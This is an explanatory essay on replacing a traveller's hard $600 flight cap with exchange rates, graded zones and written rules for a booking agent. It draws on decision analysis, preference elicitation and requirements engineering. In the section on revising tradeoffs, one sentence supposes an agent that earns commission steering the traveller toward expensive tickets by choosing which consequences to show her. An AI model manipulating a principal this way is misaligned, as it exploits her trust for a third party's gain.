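The method then adds up the votes, weighted by importance. One flight counts as at least as good as another if its total reaches a required level, such as 70%. If price and time have equal weight and seven hours is a clear difference, the $605 flight gets 100% against the $595 flight, while the $595 flight gets only 50% against the $605 flight. The agent therefore correctly picks the $605 flight.

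Figueira and colleagues also criticise ordinary weighted scores for being too sensitive. In their example, one option scores 8.125 and another 8.100, and raising one of the second option's marks from 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. The same change doesn't affect the votes in ELECTRE. But if the scores are right, options with almost equal scores are almost equally good, so reversing their order does little harm. The criticism is stronger when the scores omit something important or the data are too poor for precise comparisons.

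ELECTRE has drawbacks too. It needs two thresholds and a weight for each attribute, as well as the required level, which is another sharp cutoff. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that most versions can produce circular preferences, and that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. They don't consider this a serious flaw, because the methods are meant to help a person explore a decision, and an unstable result shows that the data don't settle it. But an agent that has to buy one ticket must still choose when the result is unstable.

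The agent can, however, use the middle zone to decide when to ask. The traveller might write, "Book anything up to $580, ask me between $580 and $650, and ignore anything more expensive." A question about the $605 flight would take attention she values at $20 and could get her a flight worth $270 more to her. To avoid too many questions, the agent should ask only if the flight in the middle zone beats the best one below it by more than her attention is worth.

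### Safety margins

Penalties and graded zones don't help if the traveller can't spend more than $600. The agent should instead set its cutoff below $600 to allow for errors in its estimates. If those errors have a standard deviation of $15 and the agent rejects every estimate above about $575, a journey that will actually cost $600 has only a 5% chance of being accepted.

The margin lowers the cutoff but leaves it just as sharp, and the agent will now reject many journeys she could afford. One that will actually cost $590 has only a 16% chance of passing. Margins can also accumulate if several people add them without telling each other. If an employer, a traveller and a developer each take off 10%, the $600 limit falls to $437. It is better to write down the true limit and the margin separately, so that nobody adds a second margin to the first.

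### When a hard line is still right

A hard line is appropriate when crossing it could cause a catastrophic or irreversible loss. Suppose an unfamiliar website offers a fare $20 below the airline's but asks for a scan of the traveller's passport, and identity theft would cost her $50,000. If the agent puts the risk of theft at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 and the fare looks worthwhile, but if the risk is actually 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 and the fare is a bad deal. The agent probably can't tell these risks apart, and one theft would wipe out the savings from 2,500 such fares. A rule like "Never send my passport to a site that isn't on this list" will occasionally cost her $20, but it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of a tiny probability.

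The actual cost can also jump at a threshold. If an employer refuses to reimburse any part of a ticket over $600, a $605 ticket costs the traveller $605, and a $600 cap is right. If the employer pays the first $600 and she pays the rest, the same ticket costs her $5, and the cap is a mistake. A company handbook might describe either policy as "maximum $600".

Slemrod concludes that notches are generally worse than smooth schedules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice and understand. The first justification is weaker for software, because an agent can calculate a penalty as easily as it can apply a cap. But a person may have to check the agent's work, and they can check a cap with just a receipt. A fixed threshold is therefore most useful when other people need to verify compliance quickly.

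A fixed threshold can also make sense when an organisation handles many similar cases and judging each one would cost more than the mistakes. Suppose a company makes 10,000 bookings a year, and its price cap leads to a worse flight in 2% of them, at an average loss of $100. The cap costs the company $20,000 a year, whereas reviewing every booking at $20 each would cost $200,000. But reviewing only the 5% of bookings closest to the cap would cost $10,000, and would pay for itself if it prevented more than half of the losses. A large number of similar cases also gives others more reason to exploit the threshold. An airline has little reason to design a fare around one traveller's $600 limit, but it might do so for a company that buys 10,000 tickets a year.

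## What does decision analysis teach about eliciting tradeoffs?

Replacing a cap with an exchange rate helps only if the rate is right, and the traveller may never have considered whether an hour is worth $20 or $60 to her. Decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on difficult choices, have elicited such rates from clients since the 1970s. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the classic procedure in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Later experiments found that most people can give such rates, but that their answers depend a lot on how they are asked.

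### Indifference questions

*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes Keeney and Raiffa's procedure, which starts with the worst and best realistic levels of each attribute. Suppose flights cost between $300 and $700 and take between 6 and 16 hours. The analyst asks the traveller whether she would rather cut the price from $700 to $300 or the flight time from 16 hours to 6, and she chooses the lower price.

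The analyst then describes two imaginary flights. One costs $700 and takes 6 hours. The other takes 16 hours, and she has to say what price would make the two equally good to her. She says $460. She would therefore accept ten more hours of travel to save $240, which makes an hour worth $24.

That is an average over the whole range. To find out whether every hour is worth the same, the analyst looks for a midpoint. If she would pay as much to cut a trip from 16 hours to 12 as from 12 hours to 6, the midpoint is 12 hours, and each cut is worth half of the $240, or $120. An hour saved is then worth $30 above 12 hours and $20 below.

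These questions are hard to answer. Sun and colleagues had to drop 68 of the 404 people who completed their questionnaire about renting an apartment, because those 68 gave answers outside the permitted ranges or the same midpoint every time.

The answers of the other 336 depended on the direction of the questions. In the first version, they adjusted their most important attribute until it balanced each of the others. In the second, they adjusted each attribute until it balanced the least important one. Both versions should give the same weights, but the middle attribute's average weight relative to the most important one was 46% in the first and 60% in the second. If price were the traveller's most important attribute and duration the middle one, an hour would be worth about $18 by the first method and $24 by the second.

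Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of whatever they are adjusting and stop too soon. The proposed remedy is to ask in both directions and fit one set of weights to all the answers. The combined weights mostly fell between the weights from each direction alone, but that is almost guaranteed when a method fits both sets of answers. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so it is unclear whether the combined weights are more accurate.

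### Swing weighting

Swing weighting, which the Dutch diabetes patients used to score glucose monitors, needs the same ranges, but its questions are easier to answer. The traveller imagines a flight with the worst price and duration, $700 and 16 hours, and says which she would improve first. She picks price, so cutting it to $300 gets 100 points. She then rates cutting the duration from 16 hours to 6 relative to that, and gives it 60.

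A dollar is therefore worth 100/400, or 0.25 points, and an hour is worth 60/10, or 6 points. Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate:

6 / 0.25 = $24 an hour

Analysts still use the method. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used it to get weights from stakeholders, and separately checked whether an additive formula suited their preferences.

The 60 points can be interpreted only alongside the ranges. Suppose the traveller considers a busier week, when the most expensive flight costs $1,100 instead of $700. The price range is now $800, so a dollar is worth only 0.125 points. If she still rates the improvements at 100 and 60, the implied value of an hour doubles to $48. To keep it at $24, she would have to lower the rating for duration to 30.

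People tend to adjust attribute weights too little when the attributes' ranges change. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) introduced an index of this adjustment, which is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. The index averaged 0.34 in that study, according to *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009). Monat also reports results from *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), which compared three methods of eliciting weights. The index was 0.12 when people rated each attribute's importance, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with indifference questions.

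If we treat the index as the share of the necessary change that a person makes, the traveller would lower her 60 points to about 41 with swing weighting, which implies $33 an hour, but only to about 56 with plain importance ratings, which implies $45 an hour. So swing weighting reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

Without prompting, people usually offer importance ratings, such as "price is 70% of my decision". Monat shows that these ratings can be badly misleading, with an example of three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price 70% of the weight, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins easily, even though it saves the buyer at most $200 and is no better than the other two on anything else.

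Monat proposes setting the ends of each scale by the buyer's experience of the whole market, instead of by the options on the list. A rule like "$40 for each hour" goes further because it uses no scale, so a new list of flights can't change how much an hour is worth.

### Splitting an attribute

How a form divides the attributes also changes the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weigh three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. The participants were 256 business students assessing a future job, according to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker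 when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

One explanation, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. In the extreme case, a traveller doesn't adjust at all. If the form lists only price, with a range of $400, and travel time, with a range of ten hours, each gets half the weight, so an hour is worth $40 to her. If the form instead splits travel time into flying time and layovers, each with a range of five hours, all three attributes get a third of the weight. Five hours are then worth $400, which doubles her value of an hour to $80.

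Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that such studies draw conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. A particular traveller may therefore not have the bias, but a company that designs one settings page for thousands of customers should still worry about the average.

### Even swaps

The third method doesn't require the traveller to state any weights. *Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020; first published in 1998) describes how to compare options by changing one attribute and adjusting another to compensate, until the options differ in only one attribute.

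Suppose now that flight A ($420, 11 hours) leaves at 10:00 and flight B ($510, 8 hours) leaves at 5:50. The traveller first decides that if B also left at 10:00, it could cost $35 more and still be exactly as good as the real B, so she replaces B with an imaginary $545 flight at 10:00. She then decides that cutting A's travel time to 8 hours would be worth another $120, so she replaces A with an imaginary 8-hour flight at $540. The two imaginary flights differ only in price, so she prefers A, which is $5 cheaper.

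Each question is about a specific change to a specific flight, which is easier to picture than the importance of time in general. Some options can also be dropped early, because there is little point in working out the swaps for a flight that is $2 cheaper than another but worse in every other way. *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2005) describes software that follows the user's answers and points out these "practically dominated" options.

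The drawback of the even swaps method for delegation is that it settles one choice without producing a rule for later ones. An agent could convert an answer of $120 for three hours into a rate of $40 an hour, but it could reuse that rate only for flights of similar length.

### Is there a true number to find?

The inconsistencies described so far could be errors in measuring preferences that people already have. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a result that is harder to explain this way. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to give up the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. One common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they set a price, and more on the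 chance of winning when they choose.

The traveller could do the same with flights. She chooses flight B over flight A, paying $90 more to save three hours. On another day, someone asks her what saving three hours is worth to her, and she says $60. Her choice implies that she values an hour at $30 or more, but her answer implies $20.

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than reporting ones they already had. A recent result fits this view, though it concerns personal values rather than money. The questionnaire in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) included pairs of questions that posed the same tradeoff in two ways, for instance as a choice and as a rating. Participants took the same stance on both questions in only about a third of the pairs, though some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers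 sorted ratings and choices into stances.

If this is right, when she says "$40 an hour" she is partly reporting a preference and partly deciding on one. This is only a limited objection to written rules, because an agent that studies her past choices is looking for the same number and can't find it either if it didn't exist before she chose. Some numbers are still better than others, since she would reject $2 and $400 immediately. She probably has a range of rates she could accept, and the question she is answering determines where in that range she ends up.

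### Asking again

Decision analysts ask for the same tradeoff in more than one way, show the person where her answers conflict, and let her revise them. The aim is a number she still accepts after seeing what it leads to. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after being prompted to think about tradeoffs.

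The traveller wrote $40 an hour in her instructions, but her ratings imply $24. An analyst would show her that at $24 an hour her agent books flight A, and she spends 11 hours travelling to save $90. If she finds that unacceptable, she can revisit her ratings. She might picture the ten extra hours more vividly, decide that avoiding them is worth as much as the $400, and give duration 100 points too, which implies $40 an hour.

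Many inconsistencies don't need resolving. With the $600 cap, B is the best of the four flights whenever an hour is worth between $30 and $80. Whether her rate is $40 or $48 therefore doesn't affect this booking, but whether it is $24 or $40 does. A sensitivity analysis checks whether such differences would change the choice, and *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* recommends a thorough one whenever the interviews have been kept short.

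Revision has its own risk, because whoever chooses which consequences to show her can influence the tradeoff she settles on. An agent that earns a commission on expensive tickets could keep showing her how tired she would be after flight A.

### Values that resist a price

Some people refuse to state any rate. Psychologists call a value protected if a person won't trade it for other things, especially money. A traveller who doesn't fly on the Sabbath may be insulted if asked how large a discount would change her mind.

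Philosophers raise a broader problem called incommensurability, which means that two values have no common measure. Suppose one flight gets the traveller to the conference dinner and another lets her stay for her father's birthday, and she can't say which is better. If the flights were equally good, taking $10 off one fare would make that flight better. But she still can't say which is better after the discount, so the flights don't seem to be equally good, and yet neither is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that representing a person's values with a utility function neglects this possibility.

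Keeney and Raiffa's book was written for such cases. According to its description, it offers a way to make "vexing trade-offs between incommensurable objectives" by systematically probing one's feelings. Decision analysts argue, in part, that a traveler has to choose a flight anyway, and whichever one she takes implies some tradeoff between what she got and what she gave up. That is true of the single choice, but an exchange rate also assumes that she would accept the same tradeoff next time, which doesn't follow.

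People who refuse to make a tradeoff also often become more willing when the question is specific. Someone who says that no amount of money could compensate for a loss of safety may still drive to the airport to save the train fare, even though driving is riskier. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different heart allocation policies, including deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after transplant and equity. Participants answered about 40 of these questions on average, and each answer ruled out some of the possible weights on those results.

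The researchers combined the resulting utility functions and used them to judge policies. The current US policy achieved 66% of the best score possible with hindsight, and a policy designed around the elicited weights achieved 95%. People can evidently make tradeoffs that involve lives. However, the method treats every answer as either a preference for one side or a tie, so it cannot record that a participant thought the two results couldn't be compared.

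An agent should usually treat a protected value as a prohibition rather than a term in the formula. "Never book a flight on a Saturday" is easy to follow and represents the traveller's view more accurately than a $10,000 penalty would. The prohibition works as long as some acceptable flight remains. When two protected values conflict, as with the dinner and the birthday, neither a rate nor a prohibition helps, and the agent should leave the decision to the traveller.

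### Language models as interviewers

A skilled analyst costs far more than a plane ticket, so most travellers will only get this kind of interview from software. Researchers have tried several designs since 2025.

The simplest method doesn't use an interview. In Jovine, Ye and colleagues' *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a person writes a paragraph about what they want. A language model turns the paragraph into weights, looks at the option that scores highest, and revises the weights. In tests on flights, headphones and exam timetables, the method did well when a weighted sum suited the person's preferences. It did worse with firm requirements, such as a strict budget for headphones, and improved when the researchers removed them. Four people who read the same paragraphs also made widely different choices, so part of the difficulty comes from the paragraphs themselves.

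The method also recreates the range effect. It rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1 across the options found, so a single $1,100 flight in the results can double the implied dollar value of an hour, even if the weights stay the same.

Other systems ask the model for dollar amounts directly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model is given a description of a traveller and estimates that she would pay at most $600 for flight A and $720 for flight B. At their actual prices of $420 and $510, A would leave her $180 better off and B $210, so B could cost $30 more before she became indifferent. If the model is asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make her indifferent, its answer should also be $30. The models' answers to the two kinds of question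 disagreed by large amounts, even when averaged over many repetitions, so no single utility function could fit them. This resembles a preference reversal, except that the answers came from a model and not from the person whose preferences they describe.

Comparisons seem to work better than scores for models, as they often do for people. In *LILO* (2025), utility estimates were more reliable when a model chose the better of two outcomes than when it rated outcomes directly from 0 to 1. But this step may not require a model. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none predicted preferences more accurately than the fitted weights.

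Models may be more useful for handling the conversation with the user. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system that turns requests such as "find a solution between the last two" into settings for conventional optimisation software, then shows the result. In tests with a simulated user, it needed to show about five to seven options, compared with 9 to 25 for two established methods. The final choices were less consistently good, particularly when the user's preferences weren't linear. Longer sessions helped. On one set of problems, making the simulated user continue raised the share of runs that found the best option from 1 in 30 to 9 in 30.

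Ceyhan also tried the system on food deliveries. In one session, the system turned the request "Now minimize delivery delay" into a strict priority. It turned the next request, "Now minimize pickup duration", into a set of weights in which the other two goals each still counted a tenth as much, even though the wording was the same. Ceyhan concludes that such systems should display the settings and let users correct them.

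An agent can follow the analysts' advice when wording its questions. The assistant in *Is That Clear?* (2026) offers two options in each clarifying question and states a benefit and a downside of each. A booking agent could ask, "Would you rather leave at 5:50, or pay $60 more to leave at 10:00?" That is much closer to an even swap than "How important is departure time to you?"

### Before giving an agent a number

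The first step is to list what matters. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note in *Generating Objectives* that this has long been considered critical. The traveller should merge overlapping items, such as layovers and total travel time, and remove anything she would never trade away, which she can write as a prohibition.

She should then write down realistic ranges in dollars and hours, and work out the exchange rate in at least two ways, such as swing weighting and choosing between real flights. If the results are far apart, she can check which flight each rate would have led to on a past trip and change whichever answer she no longer believes.

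The result can be a range instead of a single figure. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which is about grading language models, proposes declaring a range of acceptable tradeoffs and letting the software decide only when the same option wins across the whole range. The traveller might write, "An hour is worth $30 to $50 to me on trips of 5 to 16 hours. If the best flight depends on the exact dollar figure, ask me." With her $600 cap, the agent would pick B. Without it, the agent would have to ask, because the tipping point between B and D is inside the range.

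This takes some effort. Sun and colleagues' participants needed almost 17 minutes on average for two small problems, which is about $11 of the traveller's time at $40 an hour. That may be too much for one trip, but it is cheap if the agent will use the number for years.

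## What does requirements engineering teach about writing thresholds?

A company that orders software has to tell the people who will build it what it wants, much as the traveller has to tell her agent. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out and writing down what a system should do. Price limits and approval thresholds most resemble what the field calls quality requirements, which state how fast, reliable or easy to use a system must be. Olsson, Wnuk and Gorschek (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Decision making for Quality Requirements*, describe these as often subjective (people interpret them differently), relative (every system achieves them to some degree) and interacting (improving one can help or harm another).

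### From "fast" to a number

*A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements* (Glinz, 2008) shows how a request for "a highly available system" can go wrong. If the customer means round-the-clock operation but the developers assume 23 hours on working days, the system does too little. If the developers make it run round the clock when the customer only needs it from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. on working days, it costs too much. If the two sides disagree about the finished system, they can't use the request to settle who is right.

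The traditional remedy is to attach a measurement, which many engineers call a fit criterion, to each requirement. "The response time must be fast" becomes "The response time must be under half a second for 98% of the user's actions." Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* points out that even this can leave room for argument. A user may time a report until all of it appears, while the developer times it only until the first line appears. "Stay under $600" is ambiguous in a similar way, because it doesn't specify whether the limit includes the checked bag.

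### Where the numbers come from

Many quality requirements never get a number, and colleagues don't always know whether theirs have one. For *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice*, Berntsson Svensson, Gorschek and colleagues (2011) interviewed a product manager and a project leader from the same project at each of 11 companies in Sweden. Eight of the 22 said their quality requirements always had numbers. At seven companies the two gave different answers, and at one the product manager said "never" and the project leader said "always".

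Written specifications also vary in how often they give numbers for quality requirements. Berntsson Svensson, Olsson and Regnell (2013), in *An investigation of how quality requirements are specified in industrial practice*, found that 56% of the 827 quality requirements in a real specification for mobile phones had numbers. *Industrial challenges with quality requirements in safety critical software systems* reports that most quality requirements at a company that develops safety-critical systems had none. Ambiguous requirements there led to misunderstandings with customers and serious costs late in projects.

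Even when people set a numerical threshold, the number can be arbitrary. In *A Case Study Evaluation of the Guideline-Supported QUPER Model*, Berntsson Svensson and Regnell (2015) interviewed 24 people at a phone company about how they estimate the quality levels that matter to the market. Some tested rival products or used market research, but others relied on experience and "gut feeling". Some also worried that colleagues would find it easier to pick a level "out of the blue" than to learn a method. The interviews don't show how common arbitrary numbers are, but a traveller who picks $600 because it is a round number is probably not unusual.

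Tom Gilb, a consultant who has promoted numerical requirements for decades, would still prefer her $600 to "not too expensive". One of his principles, as given in Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, is "Bad numbers beat good words", because people can improve a poor number systematically. The researchers who studied the phone specification conclude more cautiously that numbers don't suit many of its quality requirements. Glinz, for example, describes an international standard that breaks usability down into 28 measurable parts but omits the percentage of failed attempts to track an order, which matters a lot on a website for casual users.

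A bad number is also more dangerous in an agent's instructions than in a specification, because an agent may act on it within seconds, while developers may spend months with a specification and can object to it. Gilb's principle therefore depends on someone going back to check the number.

### Several levels instead of one

Gilb's own method, Planguage (short for "planning language"), replaces the single number with a set of labelled entries. Lecture slides from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (2012) apply it to the requirement "The system must be easy to learn".

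| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scale (what to measure) | Time for a novice to order one item using only the online help |
| Meter (how to measure it) | Tests on 100 novices |
| Must (worst acceptable level) | Under 7 minutes, 80% of the time |
| Plan (the goal) | Under 5 minutes, 80% of the time |
| Wish | Under 3 minutes, every time |
| Past | 11 minutes on the old system |

The slides also define a novice, as someone with less than six months' experience of web applications.

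A result of five and a half minutes would look like a failure if the goal of five were the only entry, but the other entries show that it is acceptable and twice as fast as before. The "past" entry would be useful to the traveller too. If she notes that her last three tickets on a route cost between $480 and $560, anyone who reads the instruction later can tell whether $600 was meant to be generous and whether fares have since risen above it.

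Inventing a scale for every requirement would be slow. In *How to Quantify Quality*, an article for the programmers' association ACCU, Gilb (2005) advises people to reuse an existing scale, modify one if none fits, and invent their own only if that fails. A booking company could supply most of the scales its customers need.

### Finding the levels that matter

Planguage has fields for the numbers but does not specify their values. Björn Regnell and colleagues worked with industry to develop QUPER (short for "quality performance"), a procedure for choosing them. It assumes that neither benefit nor cost rises linearly with quality.

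A company first chooses a scale and places its own product and its rivals' products on it. It then estimates three breakpoints. Below the utility breakpoint, the product is too poor to sell. At or above the differentiation breakpoint, it has an advantage over its rivals. Beyond the saturation breakpoint, more quality brings no benefit. The company then looks for cost barriers, where improvement suddenly becomes much more expensive, and sets a target based on both the breakpoints and the barriers.

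Berntsson Svensson and Regnell illustrate this with a phone that stores live television for later viewing. The company's current phone stores 40 minutes, and two rivals store 20 and 160. Utility is at 15 minutes and differentiation at 50. Saturation is at 200 because films are shorter than that. Reaching 90 minutes would take new software architecture and four weeks of work, and reaching 180 would take new hardware and another 24 weeks. The target is 80 to 90 minutes, which should beat most rivals without the new hardware.

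The 24 people at the phone company tried QUPER on their own requirements. All agreed, at least slightly, that it helped them understand what level of quality they needed. Fourteen agreed that it improved decisions, and 10 were neutral. However, several had helped develop QUPER, and the study collected opinions without checking whether the targets led to better phones.

The traveller has no competitors, but *Testing Quality Requirements of a System-of-Systems in the Public Sector* (2016) argues that the breakpoints can still help when there are none. Suppose her conference opens at nine on Monday. She misses the opening if she lands at ten that morning, and gets a night's sleep if she lands on Sunday evening. Landing on Saturday may add only another hotel bill, which is a cost barrier. An agent that knows only that earlier is better might pay for the extra night.

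QUPER can also use general benchmarks in place of rivals. *QUPER-MAn* (Borg, Breid and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the maintainability of code, which outsiders can't see in a competitor's product. It marks the 10th and 90th percentiles of a large collection of other companies' code on the scale. Similarly, an agent could show the traveller the 10th and 90th percentiles of recent fares on her route before she chooses a limit.

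In a talk reported in *quper model for better requirements* (2009), Regnell recommends writing targets as intervals and warns that the breakpoints move over time.

### Goals that hold most of the time

Some goals have no clear point at which a system achieves them. Requirements engineers call these softgoals, and call a softgoal "satisficed" when a design meets it well enough. In *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, van Lamsweerde traces the use of softgoals for comparing designs to the computer scientist John Mylopoulos. An analyst marks how strongly each design helps or hurts each softgoal, from "++" to "--", and combines the marks.

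Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), object that this often ends in "undetermined". They think replacing the marks with numbers doesn't help much, because nobody can say what it means for an ambulance service to be "fast" to degree 0.7, or check the figure afterwards. A traveller who tells her agent that comfort matters "7 out of 10" creates the same difficulty.

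Their alternative is to attach probabilities to things that people can observe. The goal for London's ambulances was to reach every urgent incident within 14 minutes of the first call. Letier and van Lamsweerde first name the quantity that varies, which is the response time. They then choose the figures that measure success:

- the share of responses within 8 minutes, with a target of 50% and a current level of 35%
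- the share of responses within 14 minutes, with a target of 95% and a current level of 80%

Finally, they split the response time into parts that different people or systems control: the time to send an ambulance, the expected journey time, and any delay on the way. They can then calculate how changing one part, for example by automating dispatch, would affect the two shares.

With the 14-minute figure alone, an ambulance that takes 15 minutes would count the same as one that takes 50. The 8-minute figure adds some information about fast responses but none about very late ones. Letier and van Lamsweerde mention average response time as another possible measure, and warn that the wrong measure can lead to the wrong design.

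The traveller could write "at least a 95% chance of arriving before the conference opens". To apply this, the agent has to know which of its estimates share a cause. In a design for a mine, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that one water sensor both started the pump and set off the alarm if the pump failed, so a single fault could disable both protections. A flight and its backup can also fail for the same reason. If each has a 5% chance of cancellation, the chance of losing both is 0.25% when the reasons are unrelated, but 5% when the only likely reason is a strike at the airline that runs both.

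### What would make the rule fail?

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) observe in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. Obstacle analysis looks for conditions that would stop a goal from holding, then for ways to prevent them or recover from them. One goal of the ambulance service was to know where its vehicles were and whether they were free. That goal would fail if a crew pressed the wrong button or took a vehicle nobody had assigned to it.

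The traveller can do this for her cap in a few minutes. The airline might add a bag fee at the last step. There might be no flight under $600. She might be asleep when the agent asks for approval, or her employer might change its travel policy. The rule needs a line for each of these cases.

Nobody can list every obstacle, though. RELAX, a language for writing requirements, takes a different approach. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, in *RELAX* (2009), designed it for systems that adjust their own behaviour as conditions change. Instead of listing an alternative for each situation, the engineer marks which requirements the system may loosen. For each requirement, the engineer

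1. decides whether it must always hold, and if so leaves it alone;
2. records which conditions it depends on, what the system can observe about them, and which other requirements it affects;
3. checks whether those conditions are uncertain enough to make the requirement hard to meet every time;
4. if they are, rewrites it with a phrase such as "as close as possible to" or "as many as possible".

One example is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old who has to drink enough liquid. Special cups record how much she drinks, but she sometimes uses one to water the flowers. Step 2 can reveal this difference between the quantity measured and the quantity that matters. A booking agent has a similar problem when it can see the advertised fare but not the final price.

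RELAX gives its flexible phrases a precise meaning with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If "roughly two" runs from 1.5 to 2.5, then 2 fits it completely, 2.25 fits it partly and 3 doesn't fit it at all. But for phrases like "as close as possible to", the fit shrinks towards zero as the value moves away from the target, without ever reaching zero. So "as close as possible to $600" would technically allow a $5,000 ticket. The phrase also contains no exchange rate, and neither does a plain cap, so the person who loosens a cap still has to supply both an exchange rate and a firm upper limit.

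### The $600 cap, rewritten

With these tools, the traveller could turn "stay under $600" into the following rule, assuming that the figure comes from her employer.

| Entry | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Flights to conferences |
| Unit | US dollars for the whole ticket |
| What counts | Fare, taxes and one checked bag, but not trains, taxis or hotels |
| How to measure it | The total on the payment page, just before paying |
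| Goal | $600 or less. Among these flights, choose the lowest price plus $40 per hour of travel |
| Hard limit | Never pay more than $750 |
| Reason | My employer reimburses up to $600, and my manager has to approve anything above that |
| When to loosen the goal | If a flight between $600 and $750 beats the best cheaper one by more than $20, counting $40 per hour, or if no flight costs $600 or less |
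| Whom to ask | Me, by text message, and I will ask my manager. If I don't reply within two hours, book the best flight within the goal. If there isn't one, wait |
| Expires | June 30, 2027, or when my employer changes the policy. After that, ask before booking |

The last two entries follow the Planguage practice, which Syque illustrates, of naming who has authority over a decision and putting dates on the levels. The $20 is the value of the traveller's attention calculated earlier, and her 90% instruction still applies to flights within the goal.

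If the prices of the original four flights all include a bag, the long rule leads to the same booking as the three short instructions. Flight D beats B by only $10, so the agent doesn't ask about it.

Suppose that A, B and C each charge $45 for a checked bag, while D includes one. Counting the bag and $40 an hour, B's total rises from $830 to $875, and C no longer meets the goal. D stays at $820, $55 less than B, so the agent asks the manager for an exception. If the manager approves it, the traveller is $35 better off after the cost of the question. An agent with the short cap would have rejected D.

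Writing the rule might take her 15 minutes, which costs $10 at her own rate. The rule would save her at least that much in a single case like the one with the bag, but on many trips the extra entries will change nothing.

Glinz suggests deciding how much to write based on the value of specifying a requirement, which is the risk this removes minus the effort of writing it down. The risk depends on how likely a failure is, how much damage it would do, and how important the affected person is to the project. When the risk is high, Glinz recommends full measurement. When it is low, an example or a general direction may be enough, and people who understand each other can leave a requirement out. For example, a car buyer doesn't ask for a working engine, and a manager can give a trusted assistant a rough idea of a task.

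### Does a language model need the extra lines?

Whether an agent should be treated like that assistant depends on how well it guesses what its principal left out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured this by treating prompts as requirements documents. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. For example, the travel adviser should remind users about visas and warn them about the weather. They then put different subsets into prompts and checked whether answers from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met each requirement.

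In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 71% for requirements about format and 23% for conditional ones, such as a visa reminder that applies only to international trips. Developers don't seem to be good at telling which requirements they need to state, since the models met 65% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told.

So the traveller could probably leave out "US dollars", which most agents would assume, but she should keep the conditional entries, such as what to do when she doesn't reply.

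Unstated requirements were also less stable. When a developer replaced a model with a newer version, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. An agent that has always included the bag in the price may stop doing so after an update, even if its instructions haven't changed.

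Writing everything down can also make models less reliable. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, but the models followed others less often for no obvious reason. So each entry the traveller adds to her rule may make the agent slightly more likely to overlook another.

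Using Llama, Yang and colleagues next ran a software search for the best subset of the 19 requirements to state. Prompts for product descriptions shrank from 303 tokens to 147, and accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Prompts for travel advice shrank from 299 tokens to 170, but accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%. The search needs sample tasks and an automatic check for every requirement, which a booking company could build but a single traveller could not.

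All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may handle long lists better. The experiment didn't test spending limits or exchange rates, so it can't show whether an agent would use the $750 and the $20 correctly. The traveller can check this by changing only the number, as with other thresholds. In the bag example, the agent should ask about flight D when the hard limit is $750, and book B without mentioning D when the limit is $610.

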